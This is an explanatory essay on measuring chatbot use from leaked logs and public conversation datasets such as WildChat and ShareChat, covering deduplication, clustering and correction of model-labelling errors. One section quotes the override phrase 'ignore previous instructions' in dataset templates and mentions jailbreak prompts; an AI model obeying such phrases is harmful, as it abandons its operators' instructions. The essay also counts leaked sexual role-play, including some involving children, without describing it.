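UpGuard (2025), a security company, studied servers that run llama.cpp, free software for running AI models on one's own machine. The software has an optional page that displays the text the model is working on, which its developers strongly advise against enabling on servers in real use. In March 2025 UpGuard found about 400 servers open to the internet, of which 117 displayed their prompts. Of those 117, 50 showed a standard test question about particle physics and 44 showed nothing. The three with by far the longest prompts were running sexual role-play.

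Two of these three changed often, so UpGuard recorded them once a minute for 24 hours, which yielded 952 messages after it removed exact duplicates. It grouped the messages by their first 100 characters, which usually came from the instructions that set the scene, and counted 108 scenarios, five of which involved children. UpGuard concluded that the prevalence of such material in this narrow sample shows "how much LLMs have lowered the barrier to entry" to producing it.

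The records show that people were using open models for this purpose on at least one server. They don't support the claim about barriers, because UpGuard didn't measure how much similar text people wrote before chatbots or how hard it was to produce. The figure of 5 in 108, or 4.6 percent, also isn't an estimate for role-play chatbots in general. The scenarios came from two servers, which UpGuard picked because they were busy and whose operators had ignored the developers' advice. The standard error would be 2 percentage points if the scenarios were a random sample of all such scenarios, but another server with different users could change the figure completely.

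It is also unclear what each scenario represents. The page did not identify users, so five scenarios could come from five people or from one. Recording once a minute would miss any message that appeared and disappeared between two readings. *Security Flaw in AI Chatbots Exposes Explicit User Fantasies* (Kost, 2025), UpGuard's summary for a wider audience, calls the scenarios "user-generated", and WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) likewise describes people creating the conversations. On many role-play services, however, the opening instructions come from whoever designed the character, who may be the operator or another customer. Users still choose which character to chat with, but counting scenarios measures what the service offers as well as what its users want.

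### What made an inference from leaked bank records work

Economists have used leaked records to estimate tax evasion across a whole population. In *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2019) asked how much the richest households in Norway, Sweden and Denmark evade. Random audits, the usual method, could not measure this. The Danish audits in the study covered 18,985 taxpayers, only 663 of them in the wealthiest 1 percent, and the auditors passed suspected offshore cases to a specialist unit whose findings were not included in the results.

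The main leak came from HSBC's private bank in Switzerland, where an engineer, Hervé Falciani, copied the internal records on all 30,412 clients in 2007. The French government later passed the records to other countries. Scandinavian tax authorities looked for every account with a link to their countries and matched about 90 percent to tax returns. After exclusions, the sample had 520 households. In Denmark and Norway, investigators found that 90 to 95 percent of the account holders had not declared the income from their accounts.

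Because the authorities knew the wealth of every household in the three countries, Alstadsæter and colleagues could calculate the chance of having a hidden HSBC account at each level of wealth. The chance was 0.07 percent for households in the top 1 percent but below the top 0.5 percent, and 0.94 percent for the top 0.01 percent, about 13 times as high. Those who hid money at HSBC kept around 40 percent of their wealth there, whether moderately or extremely rich.

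One bank's records don't directly show what other banks' clients hid, so Alstadsæter and colleagues extrapolated. They started with an estimate from international banking statistics that Scandinavians held 1.6 percent of their household wealth in tax havens. They assumed that owners had hidden 90 percent of it from the tax authorities, and divided this hidden wealth among wealth groups in the proportions found in their samples, which gave the top 0.01 percent about half. Then they applied a 4.5 percent return and calculated the tax due. They estimated that the richest 0.01 percent evaded about 25 percent of the tax they owed, whereas the audits found evasion of less than 5 percent in every wealth group.

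A rougher calculation in the paper starts from HSBC's share of the world's offshore wealth, about 2 percent. If about 1 percent of the richest households hid money there and other banks were similar, then 1 percent divided by 0.02, or 50 percent, hid money somewhere. If each of them hid 40 percent of its wealth, the richest households as a group would have hidden 20 percent of everything they owned. This assumes that no household used more than one bank, which the data could not show. If some did, there would be fewer evaders, and each would have hidden more.

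The leak alone includes few of the very richest households. The three countries had 10.6 million households, so the top 0.01 percent numbered about 1,060, and 0.94 percent of those, or ten households, appeared in the leak. Two other sources made the result more credible. Records from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca, known as the Panama Papers, included 165 Norwegian and Swedish households with shell companies, and again the richest were the most likely to appear. Tax amnesties, in which people confess in return for lower penalties, provided data on 8,233 households. Alstadsæter and colleagues also varied their assumptions. Plausible changes produced estimates of evasion at the top between 20 and 30 percent, and two extreme scenarios produced estimates of 12 and 40 percent.

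The table sets out what the estimate needed and what a chatbot leak would offer in its place.

| Requirement | HSBC leak | Chat & Ask AI leak |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing who the customers are | The bank recorded the true owners, as money-laundering rules required | Email addresses and nicknames, and one person may have several accounts |
| Data on the whole population | Wealth records for every household | No register of chatbot users or of what they ask |
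| A total to scale up to | International statistics on offshore wealth | User numbers, and percentages that companies publish about their own services |
| Evidence that the firm was typical | Its wealth was spread across countries much as in all Swiss banks | No comparable check |
| Another source with different selection | Panama Papers and amnesties | Shared links, mostly from other services |

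The most important difference between the HSBC leak and a chat leak is where the trait used to sort people comes from. Alstadsæter and colleagues sorted people by household wealth, which came from registers that covered everyone, so they could see who was missing from the list of account holders. They needed the leak only to find out who had an account and how much was in it. In a chat leak, the topic exists only in the leaked text, and nobody has a list of everyone who asked a chatbot about health to compare with the app's customers. Size does not explain the difference, since HSBC held about 2 percent of offshore wealth and Chat & Ask AI's 25 million users equal about 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's billion.

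Comparing the amnesty data with the HSBC leak suggests a way to study who chooses to share. Evaders chose whether to confess, much as chatbot users choose whether to share, while nobody chose to be in the HSBC files. Among households between the top 5 and top 0.5 percent, the odds of using an amnesty were 32.8 times the odds of appearing in the leak, compared with 20.4 times for the top 0.1 percent. The richest evaders were therefore about 0.6 times as likely to come forward as the moderately rich ones, a figure analogous to a relative sharing rate. This difference had little effect on the main result, as the top 0.01 percent held 55 percent of the hidden wealth in the leak and 48 percent in the amnesties.

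An analyst with both the complete records of a chatbot and its public links could calculate a relative sharing rate for each topic by dividing the topic's share of the links by its share of the records. If health made up 16 percent of the records and 8.7 percent of the links, its rate would be about one half. These rates could help correct collections of links from similar services, provided that people share in the same way on each.

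### How ethics limits what researchers can measure

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers, made over three months, for researchers. It had replaced each customer's name with a number. Within days two New York Times reporters identified number 4417749 as a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who had searched for landscapers in her town and for people with her surname. AOL withdrew the file, but copies had already spread.

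The numbers did not protect her because her searches revealed where she lived and whom she knew. Chats are longer and more personal than searches. The companion apps' records had no names but included internet addresses and device identifiers, which, according to heise online, can often be linked to people through earlier leaks. The AOL case also shows how easily a reader can misunderstand such a record. The widow had searched for hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder, but she told the reporters that she looked up illnesses for worried friends, so a study that counted her as a patient would have misclassified her as well as exposed her.

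People whose conversations appear in a leaked database never agreed to let anyone else read them. Supporters of using these records argue that the conversations are already exposed, that a study adds little harm, and that the public has an interest in knowing what chatbots tell suicidal people or children. But every additional copy can also leak, and the people affected can't object because they don't know their conversations are being used. To ask for their consent, researchers would have to use the contact details exposed in the leak.

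Universities generally leave such decisions to review boards, which must approve research on people. American federal rules treat information as private if someone gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to become public. A message to a chatbot fits that description even if the company left its storage unsecured. But the rules exempt research on identifiable information that is publicly available, so a board has to decide whether an open server makes a conversation public. Security companies and newsrooms usually have no such board, which helps explain why most published findings about chat leaks come from them.

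Careful handling can make a finding impossible to repeat. UpGuard read only what the servers displayed to any visitor and sent them nothing. Harry told Codeway about its fault, and the company fixed it within hours. That protected the users, but nobody can now draw a better sample from the same database. The tax researchers avoided this problem because governments kept the HSBC files. Officials did the matching, and Alstadsæter and colleagues published tables by wealth group without releasing anyone's record. A data protection authority that held a leaked chat database could similarly let analysts submit questions and receive only counts.

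Removing private conversations from a leaked database can make sensitive topics look less common than they were. Software detected possible personal information in about 59 percent of Zhang and colleagues' ShareGPT conversations. Suppose health makes up 10 percent of the conversations in a leaked database, and the software flags 80 percent of those and 57 percent of the rest. If an analyst drops every flagged conversation, health's share falls to 4.9 percent. Shared links have roughly the same bias because users are reluctant to share private conversations. Replacing names with placeholders keeps the conversations and their topics but makes it harder to tell whether two accounts belong to one person.

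A researcher may also have software label the messages so that nobody reads them. Nobody can then check how often the labels are wrong, which matters most for rare and alarming subjects, where a few false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If the software may not read the text either, the researcher can still use account numbers and timestamps to count users and see how often they came back and at what hours. That would be enough to settle whether the average Chat & Ask AI user had 12 or 23 messages on file.

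## Cleaning the records and choosing what to count

A raw collection of chats contains copies, tests and traffic from automated programs. Analysts usually remove these before calculating percentages, which can eliminate most of the data. WildChat-4.8M, the later release of the WildChat conversations, runs from March 2023 to July 2025. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) used it to train a program that imitates chatbot users, starting from a version without toxic conversations. The table shows how many conversations remained after each step. The total for the full release comes from *Bowling with ChatGPT*.

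| Step | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| Full release | 4,743,336 |
| Remove toxic conversations | 3,199,860 |
| Remove identical copies | 2,869,082 |
| Remove conversations already in the first release | 2,110,103 |
| Keep only English | 1,016,665 |
| Remove chats whose first message contains a widely repeated phrase | 247,830 |

Cleaning left only 5 percent of the records. Those records suit a program that needs varied examples of how people write, but they would not be suitable for estimating what people use ChatGPT for unless the discarded 95 percent had the same mix of topics or did not count as use.

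### Copies of the same conversation

Chatbot software often sends the model the whole conversation so far with each new message. If a log stores every request, a chat of *n* turns leaves *n* records that together contain *n*(*n* + 1)/2 turns. A 20-turn chat leaves 210 turns, of which 190, or 90 percent, are repeats. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) rebuilt these cumulative records for 5,000 WildChat conversations and found that 80 percent of the text was repetition. The share was 22 percent in chats of two to four turns and more than 91 percent in chats of 20 to 49 turns. An analyst who treated each record as a separate conversation would count a 20-turn chat 20 times, so topics that lead to long chats would look more common than they are.

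Snapshots of the same chat saved at different points begin identically and differ only at the end, so a search for exact duplicates misses them. Researchers usually keep the longest version of each chat. Shared links can create the same problem when a user shares a conversation, continues it and shares it again. The same link can also appear in many places. *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development* (2025) collected ChatGPT links from the code-hosting site GitHub, where developers paste the same link into several files at once, and kept one record per link.

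Near-duplicates are harder to judge. Removing identical conversations cut the non-toxic part of WildChat's first release by only 1.4 percent, from 837,989 to 826,319. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) also removed similar conversations, which it identified by estimating how many short phrases two texts share, and went from about 990,000 to 520,000. Some of the removed conversations were genuine use. The reader in Gupta and colleagues' study who asked for more than 30 versions of one time-travel romance presumably wanted each of them, and this step could reduce them to one. Chatbots rarely give exactly the same long answer twice, so a record that repeats both the question and the answer is probably a storage error, while one that repeats only the question is a second request.

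### WildChat's traffic spikes

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) traced the spikes late in WildChat-4.8M to programs using the free website as a back end. These programs send the same long instructions every time and change only the material at the end. Hicke and Tomlinson called a conversation templated if at least 99 others began with the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, accounting for 39 percent of the 3.2 million conversations. One had the model check whether a text was a job advertisement, and another had it translate recipes from English into French. The largest, with 200,698 conversations, told the model to play an AI called Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go.

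Removing the templated conversations cut the spikes by more than half, but the daily numbers of conversations and users remained far too high. The definition of a templated conversation would have missed a program that varied its opening lines. The share of conversations from returning users also fell during the spikes. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore dropped everything after August 2024 but kept the earlier templated conversations. Repeating the analysis without them hardly changed the trends.

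The cutoff discards 11 months of real visitors along with the programs, so the remaining data can't show how people used newer models. Removing templates can also discard real use, because people reuse prompts too. The second-largest template, with 145,547 conversations, asks for descriptions to feed into the image generator Midjourney. It is the only one of the ten largest that did not occur in intense spikes after the cutoff, as you would expect if many people had copied a popular prompt. Even the Zexy traffic may contain messages that players typed, which would be evidence of what people say to chatbots but not of what they do on a chatbot's website.

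Stricter rules remove more conversations generated by programs, but also more written by people. The last step in the table above removed every conversation whose first message contained a seven-word phrase that appeared more than 100 times in the collection. Such a phrase can be as ordinary as "Please write me a short story about". The rule removed 36 percent of the English conversations in the first release and 76 percent in the later one, which the simulator study attributes to the number of repeated queries. Some of the increase comes from the fixed threshold. A phrase that occurs in one conversation in 8,000 would appear about 59 times among the 474,405 English conversations of the first release, and be allowed, but about 127 times among the 1,016,665 of the later one, and be removed. A threshold set as a share of the collection would avoid this.

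*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) looked for scripted accounts instead. It flagged a user if the same stretch of 120 characters appeared in at least eight messages, or in five if the repeated text made up a large enough share of what the user wrote. This removed 5,777 accounts and left 92,557. The reader with the time-travel romance, who pasted long passages unchanged from one request to the next, could easily have been flagged.

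### Tests, jailbreaks and unwanted subjects

Some people only want to see whether the chatbot works. Hicke and Tomlinson found that most conversations a model labeled as unfinished tasks had no real task, such as those where the user typed only "Hi". Removing these conversations raises the share of every other topic by the same factor, which is fine if the claim is only about people who had a task.

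Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules, are harder to identify. Three of WildChat's ten largest templates include the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but they ask for film descriptions, checks on job advertisements and summaries of those advertisements. A search for that phrase would count their 72,825 conversations as attacks. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* used a language model to score how far each person treated the chatbot as a personal assistant, rather than as a jailbreak target or a service for programs. Filtering by this score is useful for studying personal assistants, but the filtered collection can't show how common personal use is.

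A filter meant to exclude one heavy user can also remove other people's conversations. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) removed every conversation that mentioned Natsuki, Sayori, Monika or Yuri, characters in the game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, to exclude one prolific writer. This rule also removes other fans' conversations about those characters and requests for help with an email to a colleague named Monika.

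Removing toxic conversations also changes the mix of topics. Gupta and colleagues counted 195,271 fiction conversations among the 573,453 in the English part of the first WildChat release. Software had flagged 67,744 of the fiction conversations as toxic, or 35 percent, compared with 7 percent of the others. Without the flagged conversations, fiction's share drops from 34 to 27 percent. The non-toxic version of WildChat already leaves them out, so researchers who start from it may not notice the change.

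### Shared addresses, languages and missing names

WildChat identifies users by scrambled network address, so a university or a mobile phone company can look like one very busy person. Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations, the highest number that at least ten addresses had reached. The filter excluded only 3,099 addresses, or 0.17 percent, but they had produced 677,000 conversations, 21 percent of the total. It catches busy networks and probably many programs, but also the heaviest individual users. In Gupta and colleagues' data, 2 percent of the fiction users produced more than 80 percent of the fiction.

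*Edit Recommendation* (2026) counts each combination of IP address and browser as a user. This separates people on the same network if their browsers differ, but counts a person who uses both a phone and a laptop as two users. The paper drops addresses shared by four or more of these users, as well as people who write in three or more languages, which would exclude some large households and many language learners. A limit on conversations per address cannot catch a program that keeps changing its address, and the spikes Hicke and Tomlinson found appeared in the number of addresses as well as the number of conversations.

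Language filters are easy to apply and remove many conversations. Keeping only those in English halved WildChat-4.8M. Its language label is the most common language in a conversation, so when an English speaker pastes in a long Spanish letter to translate, the conversation may be labeled Spanish. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* also excluded English conversations with foreign text in the user's messages, including translation requests. After such filtering, translation would look rare among English speakers even if it were common.

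WildChat marks a conversation as redacted if software found personal information or a secret such as an API key, a password that lets one program use another. Dropping all redacted conversations therefore loses some programming conversations as well as private letters. Keeping them is better, but the placeholders that replace the details can hide the subject. Yan and colleagues removed names from ShareChat, so a question about a politician may be unrecognisable there. Analysts should also look for duplicates before removing names, because two people's job applications can look identical afterwards.

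### Counting conversations, people, messages or time

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot. Ninety-five have one chat each, and 10 percent of those chats are about code. The other five have 100 chats each, and 60 percent of those are about code. Code then accounts for 309.5 of the 595 chats, or 52 percent. Averaged across people, its share is (95 × 10% + 5 × 60%)/100, or 12.5 percent. If a code chat has eight messages and any other chat has four, code accounts for about 68 percent of messages.

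| What the analyst counts | Code's share |
|---|---|
| Messages | 68% |
| Chats | 52% |
| People who asked about code at least once | 14.5% |
| The average person's use | 12.5% |

All four are correct. A company planning its computing capacity needs the share of messages, while a teacher who wants to know how many people program with chatbots needs the share of people. "Half of chatbot use is coding" fairly summarizes the chats, but most readers would take it to be about people, and only one in seven people asked about code at all.

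The gap can be just as large in real data. Fiction made up 34 percent of English WildChat conversations, but only 7.1 percent when Gupta and colleagues kept one conversation per user. The lower figure is closer to what the website's typical visitor wanted, while the higher one describes what the site produced.

Counting by user requires identifying the users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports that nearly 95 percent of the 2.6 million users in the full WildChat-4.8M had only one conversation and about 99 percent had fewer than ten. But a person or program whose IP address changes often looks like many occasional users. Gupta and colleagues merged addresses in the same state that had sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to about 10,000 estimated users. They warn that this can merge strangers who used the same template. Averaging by user therefore doesn't always remove the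 influence of automated traffic, since a program that sent 100,000 requests from 100,000 addresses would have as much weight as 100,000 people.

To compare groups of users, Hicke and Tomlinson averaged each user's conversations within a day, then averaged that user's days, and then averaged the users. As a result, someone who sends 50 requests in one afternoon counts no more than someone who sends one, and a busy day counts no more than any other day in that person's history.

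Time is an unreliable measure of use because chat records rarely show how long anyone paid attention. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the donors' conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average but had only six turns each, presumably because people returned to old chats. Yan and colleagues found that ChatGPT users in ShareChat took an average of 26 minutes to reply to an answer, even with the slowest 1 percent excluded. Some of those users may have been reading or trying out the answer, and others may have been doing something else.

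### What the missing names do to the margin of error

The usual formula for sampling error assumes that every conversation is a separate draw. But if one person shared 50 conversations about the same novel, the fiftieth adds little to what the first showed. Statisticians call this clustering. They measure it with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate (the square of its standard error):

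design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *ρ* measures how alike one person's conversations are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' conversations) to 1 (all on the same topic). The value *m* is the number of conversations per person if everyone contributed the same number. Otherwise it is the sum of the squares of each person's number of conversations, divided by the total number of conversations, which gives heavy contributors more weight. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample with the same expected error.

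Suppose that *ρ* is 0.3 and an analyst finds that 20 percent of 10,000 shared links concern code. The table shows how the error in that estimate depends on who shared the links.

| Who shared the 10,000 links | *m* | Design effect | Standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people, one each | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 10,000 |
| 2,500 people, four each | 4 | 1.9 | 0.55 | 5,300 |
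| 5,000 people with one each and 100 with 50 each | 25.5 | 8.35 | 1.2 | 1,200 |

The collections could look the same to the analyst, because a shared link usually doesn't identify the user. Reporting a standard error of 0.4 points assumes the first row. The Perplexity conversations in ShareChat, at 3.6 per person, come close to the second row. But we can't tell from an average whether a few people supplied most of the links, which matters more. Not knowing who shared each link also limits claims about people, since 10,000 links could come from 10,000 people or from 200.

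Clustering can be extreme, as it is in WildChat. *Bowling with ChatGPT* reports a mean of 1.8 conversations per user and a standard deviation of 247.9. Since *m* equals the mean plus the variance divided by the mean, it is about 34,000, and at least one supposed user must have had that many conversations. Even with *ρ* at 0.1, the 4.7 million conversations would carry about as much information as 1,400 independent ones. After Hicke and Tomlinson's filter, no address has more than 161 conversations. With the same *ρ*, the design effect could then be at most 17, and the remaining 2.5 million conversations would carry as much information as at least 148,000 independent ones. The filter thus makes estimates much more precise, but it leaves out the heaviest users.

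*DevGPT* (2023), a collection of ChatGPT links found mostly on GitHub, records the page where each link appeared and who posted it. The poster may not be the person who had the conversation, but an analyst can still treat all the links from one poster as a cluster. To calculate the margin of error, the analyst can draw posters at random with replacement, take all of each one's links, recompute the percentage, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results includes the effect of heavy posters. If a dataset doesn't identify posters, the analyst can group links by the website that published them or by nearly identical prompts, and report the margin of error under several assumptions about how many people the links came from.

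## Sorting conversations by topic and correcting for labelling errors

Even after cleaning, a collection usually holds too many conversations for people to read, so analysts have a language model sort them. They write a fixed list of categories, put it into a prompt with examples of each, and run the prompt on every message or conversation. The model assigns one category each time, and the analysts count the totals. To find out how often the model is wrong, people label a small validation set and compare their labels with the model's.

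Yan and colleagues sorted the users' messages in ShareChat this way, with a 24-category prompt that matches the one OpenAI used in its 2025 study of ChatGPT. They gave the conversation to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and asked it what the user wanted in the last message. They then used a program to clean up answers that did not exactly match a category name, and merged the 24 categories into seven groups.

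Some uses that readers care about, such as emotional support, have no category of their own. In this prompt, "I'm feeling worried" falls under relationships and personal reflection, "Give me tips for reducing stress" under health, and "I want you to be my AI girlfriend" under role play. An analyst estimating how much of ShareChat is emotional support could count one of these categories or parts of all three, and the estimate would depend on that choice even if the model labelled every conversation correctly.

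The prompt describes requests that fit no category as "pretty rare", yet the group called Other/Unknown averaged 19.0 percent across the five services and reached 25.5 percent for Claude. Yan and colleagues think Claude's figure probably reflects complicated requests that are hard to sort. Because so many messages are unsorted, the true shares of the other categories could be much higher. The share for seeking information would rise from 39.6 percent to 49 percent if the unsorted messages had the same mix as the rest, and to 59 percent if they were all requests for information.

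### How well people and models agree

ShareChat's machine labels agreed with human judgement on 82 percent of 100 English messages, which two authors labelled independently before settling their disagreements. With so few messages, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 73 to 88 percent. The macro-F1 score was lower, at 76.9 percent. A category's F1 score combines the share of messages given its label that belong in the category with the share of messages belonging in the category that were given its label. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The lower score suggests that the model did worse on rare categories, but 100 messages across 24 categories average about four each, too few to show which ones. The test also doesn't measure how well the model sorts the 38 percent of ShareChat conversations that are not in English.

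Two people who label the same messages will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of cases on which the two labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. ShareChat's two labellers had a kappa of 0.701.

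Hicke and Tomlinson got a much lower kappa when they tested a label for whether the chatbot had completed the user's task. They drew 300 WildChat conversations, 100 for each of the three labels the model had assigned, and both judged them without seeing those labels. The table includes only the 254 conversations in English.

| First person's label | Second: not completed | Second: partly completed | Second: completed |
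|---|---|---|---|
| Not completed | 15 | 7 | 51 |
| Partly completed | 1 | 12 | 30 |
| Completed | 1 | 7 | 130 |

The two people agreed on 157 conversations, or 62 percent. But the first chose "completed" for 54 percent of the conversations and the second for 83 percent, so they would have agreed on 49 percent by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.62 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.25. In more than half the disagreements, the first person called the conversation not completed and the second called it completed. Most of these were the "Hi" conversations, in which the user had no real task.

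The model's label matched the first person's on 52 percent of the sample and the second person's on 39 percent. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that the figures would be 72 and 81 percent across all of WildChat, because the model labels most conversations "completed" and people usually agree with that label. But when the model labelled a conversation "not completed", the first person agreed in 55 of 93 cases and the second in only 13 of 98. A claim about how often chatbots fail their users would depend entirely on this label. Hicke and Tomlinson treat the label as a sign of whether the user had a concrete task.

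Hicke and Tomlinson's labels for the purpose and subject of a conversation are better supported. They adapted prompts tested in 2024 by Wan and colleagues, who found kappas of 0.57 and 0.70 for agreement between the model and the consensus of human labellers. But that test used GPT-4, while Hicke and Tomlinson used the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which may make different mistakes.

To protect privacy, OpenAI's researchers did not read users' messages, according to the company's *How people are using ChatGPT*, so nobody could check the labels on the messages in the study. They tested the labelling prompts on WildChat instead. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* criticises the test for using only 149 conversations, and reports a kappa between the human labellers of 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for interaction quality. When people disagree that much, a model can't agree closely with all of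 them.

### How labelling errors change a percentage

A model's accuracy does not show whether its errors raise or lower the measured share of a category. Suppose that 40 of 100 messages are requests for information, and two models each label 82 of the 100 correctly. If the first model's 18 errors are all requests it missed, the measured share is 22 percent. If the second model's errors are all other messages wrongly labelled as requests, the measured share is 58 percent.

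Analysts therefore measure two rates for each category. Sensitivity (*Se*) is the proportion of conversations truly in the category that the model puts there. Specificity (*Sp*) is the proportion of all other conversations that the model correctly leaves out, so 1 − *Sp* is the false-positive rate. If the true share of a use is *p*, the model labels *Se* × *p* of the collection correctly and adds (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*) by mistake. The observed share *q* is the sum:

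*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

Suppose that emotional support makes up 2 percent of chats and that a model detects it with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 97 percent. The model correctly labels 1.8 percent of the collection as emotional support and wrongly labels another 2.9 percent (3 percent of the remaining 98). The measured share is therefore 4.7 percent, more than twice the true share, and fewer than four in ten of the labelled chats are correct. The table shows how the same model performs at other true shares.

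| True share | Observed share | Labelled chats that belong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 3.4% | 13% |
| 2% | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 77% |
| 30% | 29.1% | 93% |

The two kinds of error cancel out when the true share is 23 percent. The observed share is too high when the true share is below that and too low when it is above. The observed share hardly changes between the top two rows, even though the true share is five times as large in the second. Reports about rare and alarming uses often rest on categories this small, and a journalist who opens a few labelled chats will find real examples even when the share is overstated.

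The labels can still put an upper limit on how common a rare use is. Since *q* is at least *Se* × *p*, the true share can't be more than *q*/*Se*. OpenAI's 2025 study put messages about relationships and personal reflection at 1.9 percent of ChatGPT use. If the model caught only half of them, the true share would be at most 3.8 percent. If it wrongly put 1.9 percent of other messages in this category, the true share could be zero. Such messages are a small part of ChatGPT use in either case, but nobody could tell from this figure whether their share had doubled from one year to the next.

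### Correcting the observed share

The formula can be turned round to recover the true share:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on imperfect medical tests. Applied to the example, the estimator gives (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1)/0.87, or 2 percent. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a related correction to 2,977 British police incident logs. The model found signs of mental ill health in 29.4 percent of the logs, which fell to 22.9 percent after the correction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 19.4 to 26.7. Most of the uncertainty came from not knowing the error rates exactly. With perfect labels, the interval for that many logs would have been less than half as wide.

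For a rare use, that uncertainty can be larger than the share being estimated. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, with a sensitivity of 61 in 70 and a specificity of 91 in 94, close to the rates in the example. Three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate of about 1 to 9 percent. If the emotional-support model had got the same results on a test of that size, an observed share of 4.7 percent could mean a true share anywhere from zero to about 4 percent. With a false-positive rate of 9 percent, the formula gives a negative share.

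*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless when only about one report in a thousand is a true case. The study therefore applies the correction only to reports that a first pass had picked out, 78 percent of which were real cases. An analyst of chats could do the same by searching for words such as "lonely" or "panic" and labelling only the matches. This would miss conversations without those words, so the count would be a minimum unless people also read a random sample of the rest.

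The correction can also fail when a model misses too much. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a model that checked AI agents' conversations for faults and caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of fault present. In one batch, the model flagged no faults. Zero divided by any sensitivity is zero, so the correction could not recover the faults the model had missed.

The denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that gives the label equally often to chats that belong and chats that don't. The smaller *J* is, the more the correction magnifies errors in its inputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports that a model grading biology answers from two others had a *J* of 0.09 for one and 0.38 for the other. Fiedler found that using the same error rates to compare two systems can give a confident result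 in the wrong direction.

ShareChat uses 100 messages as the test for five services, so a correction based on them can miss differences in error rates between services. Suppose emotional support is 2 percent of chats on two services and the model's sensitivity is 90 percent on both, but its false-positive rate is 3 percent on the first and 5 percent on the second, perhaps because users of the second write more fiction about unhappy people. The observed shares would be 4.7 and 6.7 percent. Applying the same correction to both would leave a gap of more than two percentage points, even though the true shares are equal.

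Correcting one collection's labels with error rates measured on another is risky because the rates can differ. If a topic label has a false-positive rate of 5 percent in WildChat, which is rich in fiction, but only 1 percent in a company's logs, and 2.8 percent of the logs receive that label, correcting with WildChat's rate would give a share below zero. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends drawing validation cases with the same random procedure and weights as the sample used for the estimate.

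### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

If people must read a random sample anyway, they could ignore the model and estimate the share directly from their own labels. In the example, 1,500 human-labelled chats would estimate the 2 percent share with a standard error of 0.36 percentage points. Using 1,500 chats that don't belong to the topic to estimate only the false-positive rate, and then applying the formula, would give a standard error of about 0.5 points. But ignoring the machine labels discards useful information, since they cover the whole collection.

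Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. People label a random part of the collection, and the model labels everything. The analyst takes the model's share for the whole collection and adds the average difference between the human and machine labels in the part that people read. A later version, PPI++, uses only a fraction *λ* of the machine labels' information:

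estimate = human share in the sample + *λ* × (machine share in the whole collection − machine share in the sample)

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the original method, and 0 gives the human count alone. Suppose the model labels 4.7 percent of the collection as emotional support. People read 1,000 random chats and find 23 real cases, or 2.3 percent, while the model labels 55 of the same chats, or 5.5 percent, as emotional support. By chance, the sample seems to contain too many chats that the model labels this way, so the original method lowers the estimate to 2.3 + (4.7 − 5.5), or 1.5 percent. With the error rates in the example, the best *λ* is 0.38, which gives 2.0 percent. Neither calculation divides by *J*, as the Rogan–Gladen formula does, and Fiedler found that PPI++ deteriorated more slowly than that formula as the labeller got worse.

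*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for how much reading this saves. The number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about *R*², the square of the correlation between the human and machine labels. For the emotional-support model *R*² is 0.33, so 1,000 human labels with the machine labels are worth about 1,500 without them. If the same model were counting a use with a true share of 30 percent, *R*² would be 0.77 and about 350 human labels would match those 1,500. The machine labels help least with rare uses, for which human labels are hardest to collect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen formula with both prediction-powered methods, but its simulations cover only true shares from 10 to 90 percent and so leave out rarer uses.

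*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) points out that survey statisticians have long used the same calculations under other names. It tests them on a benchmark of questions sorted into 34 types, grading a tenth of one model's answers to estimate its accuracy on each type. When the predictions were weak and came from a single earlier model, the original method had a typical error of about 10.6 points, compared with 8.2 for the graded answers alone. Tuning *λ* reduced this error to about 8 points.

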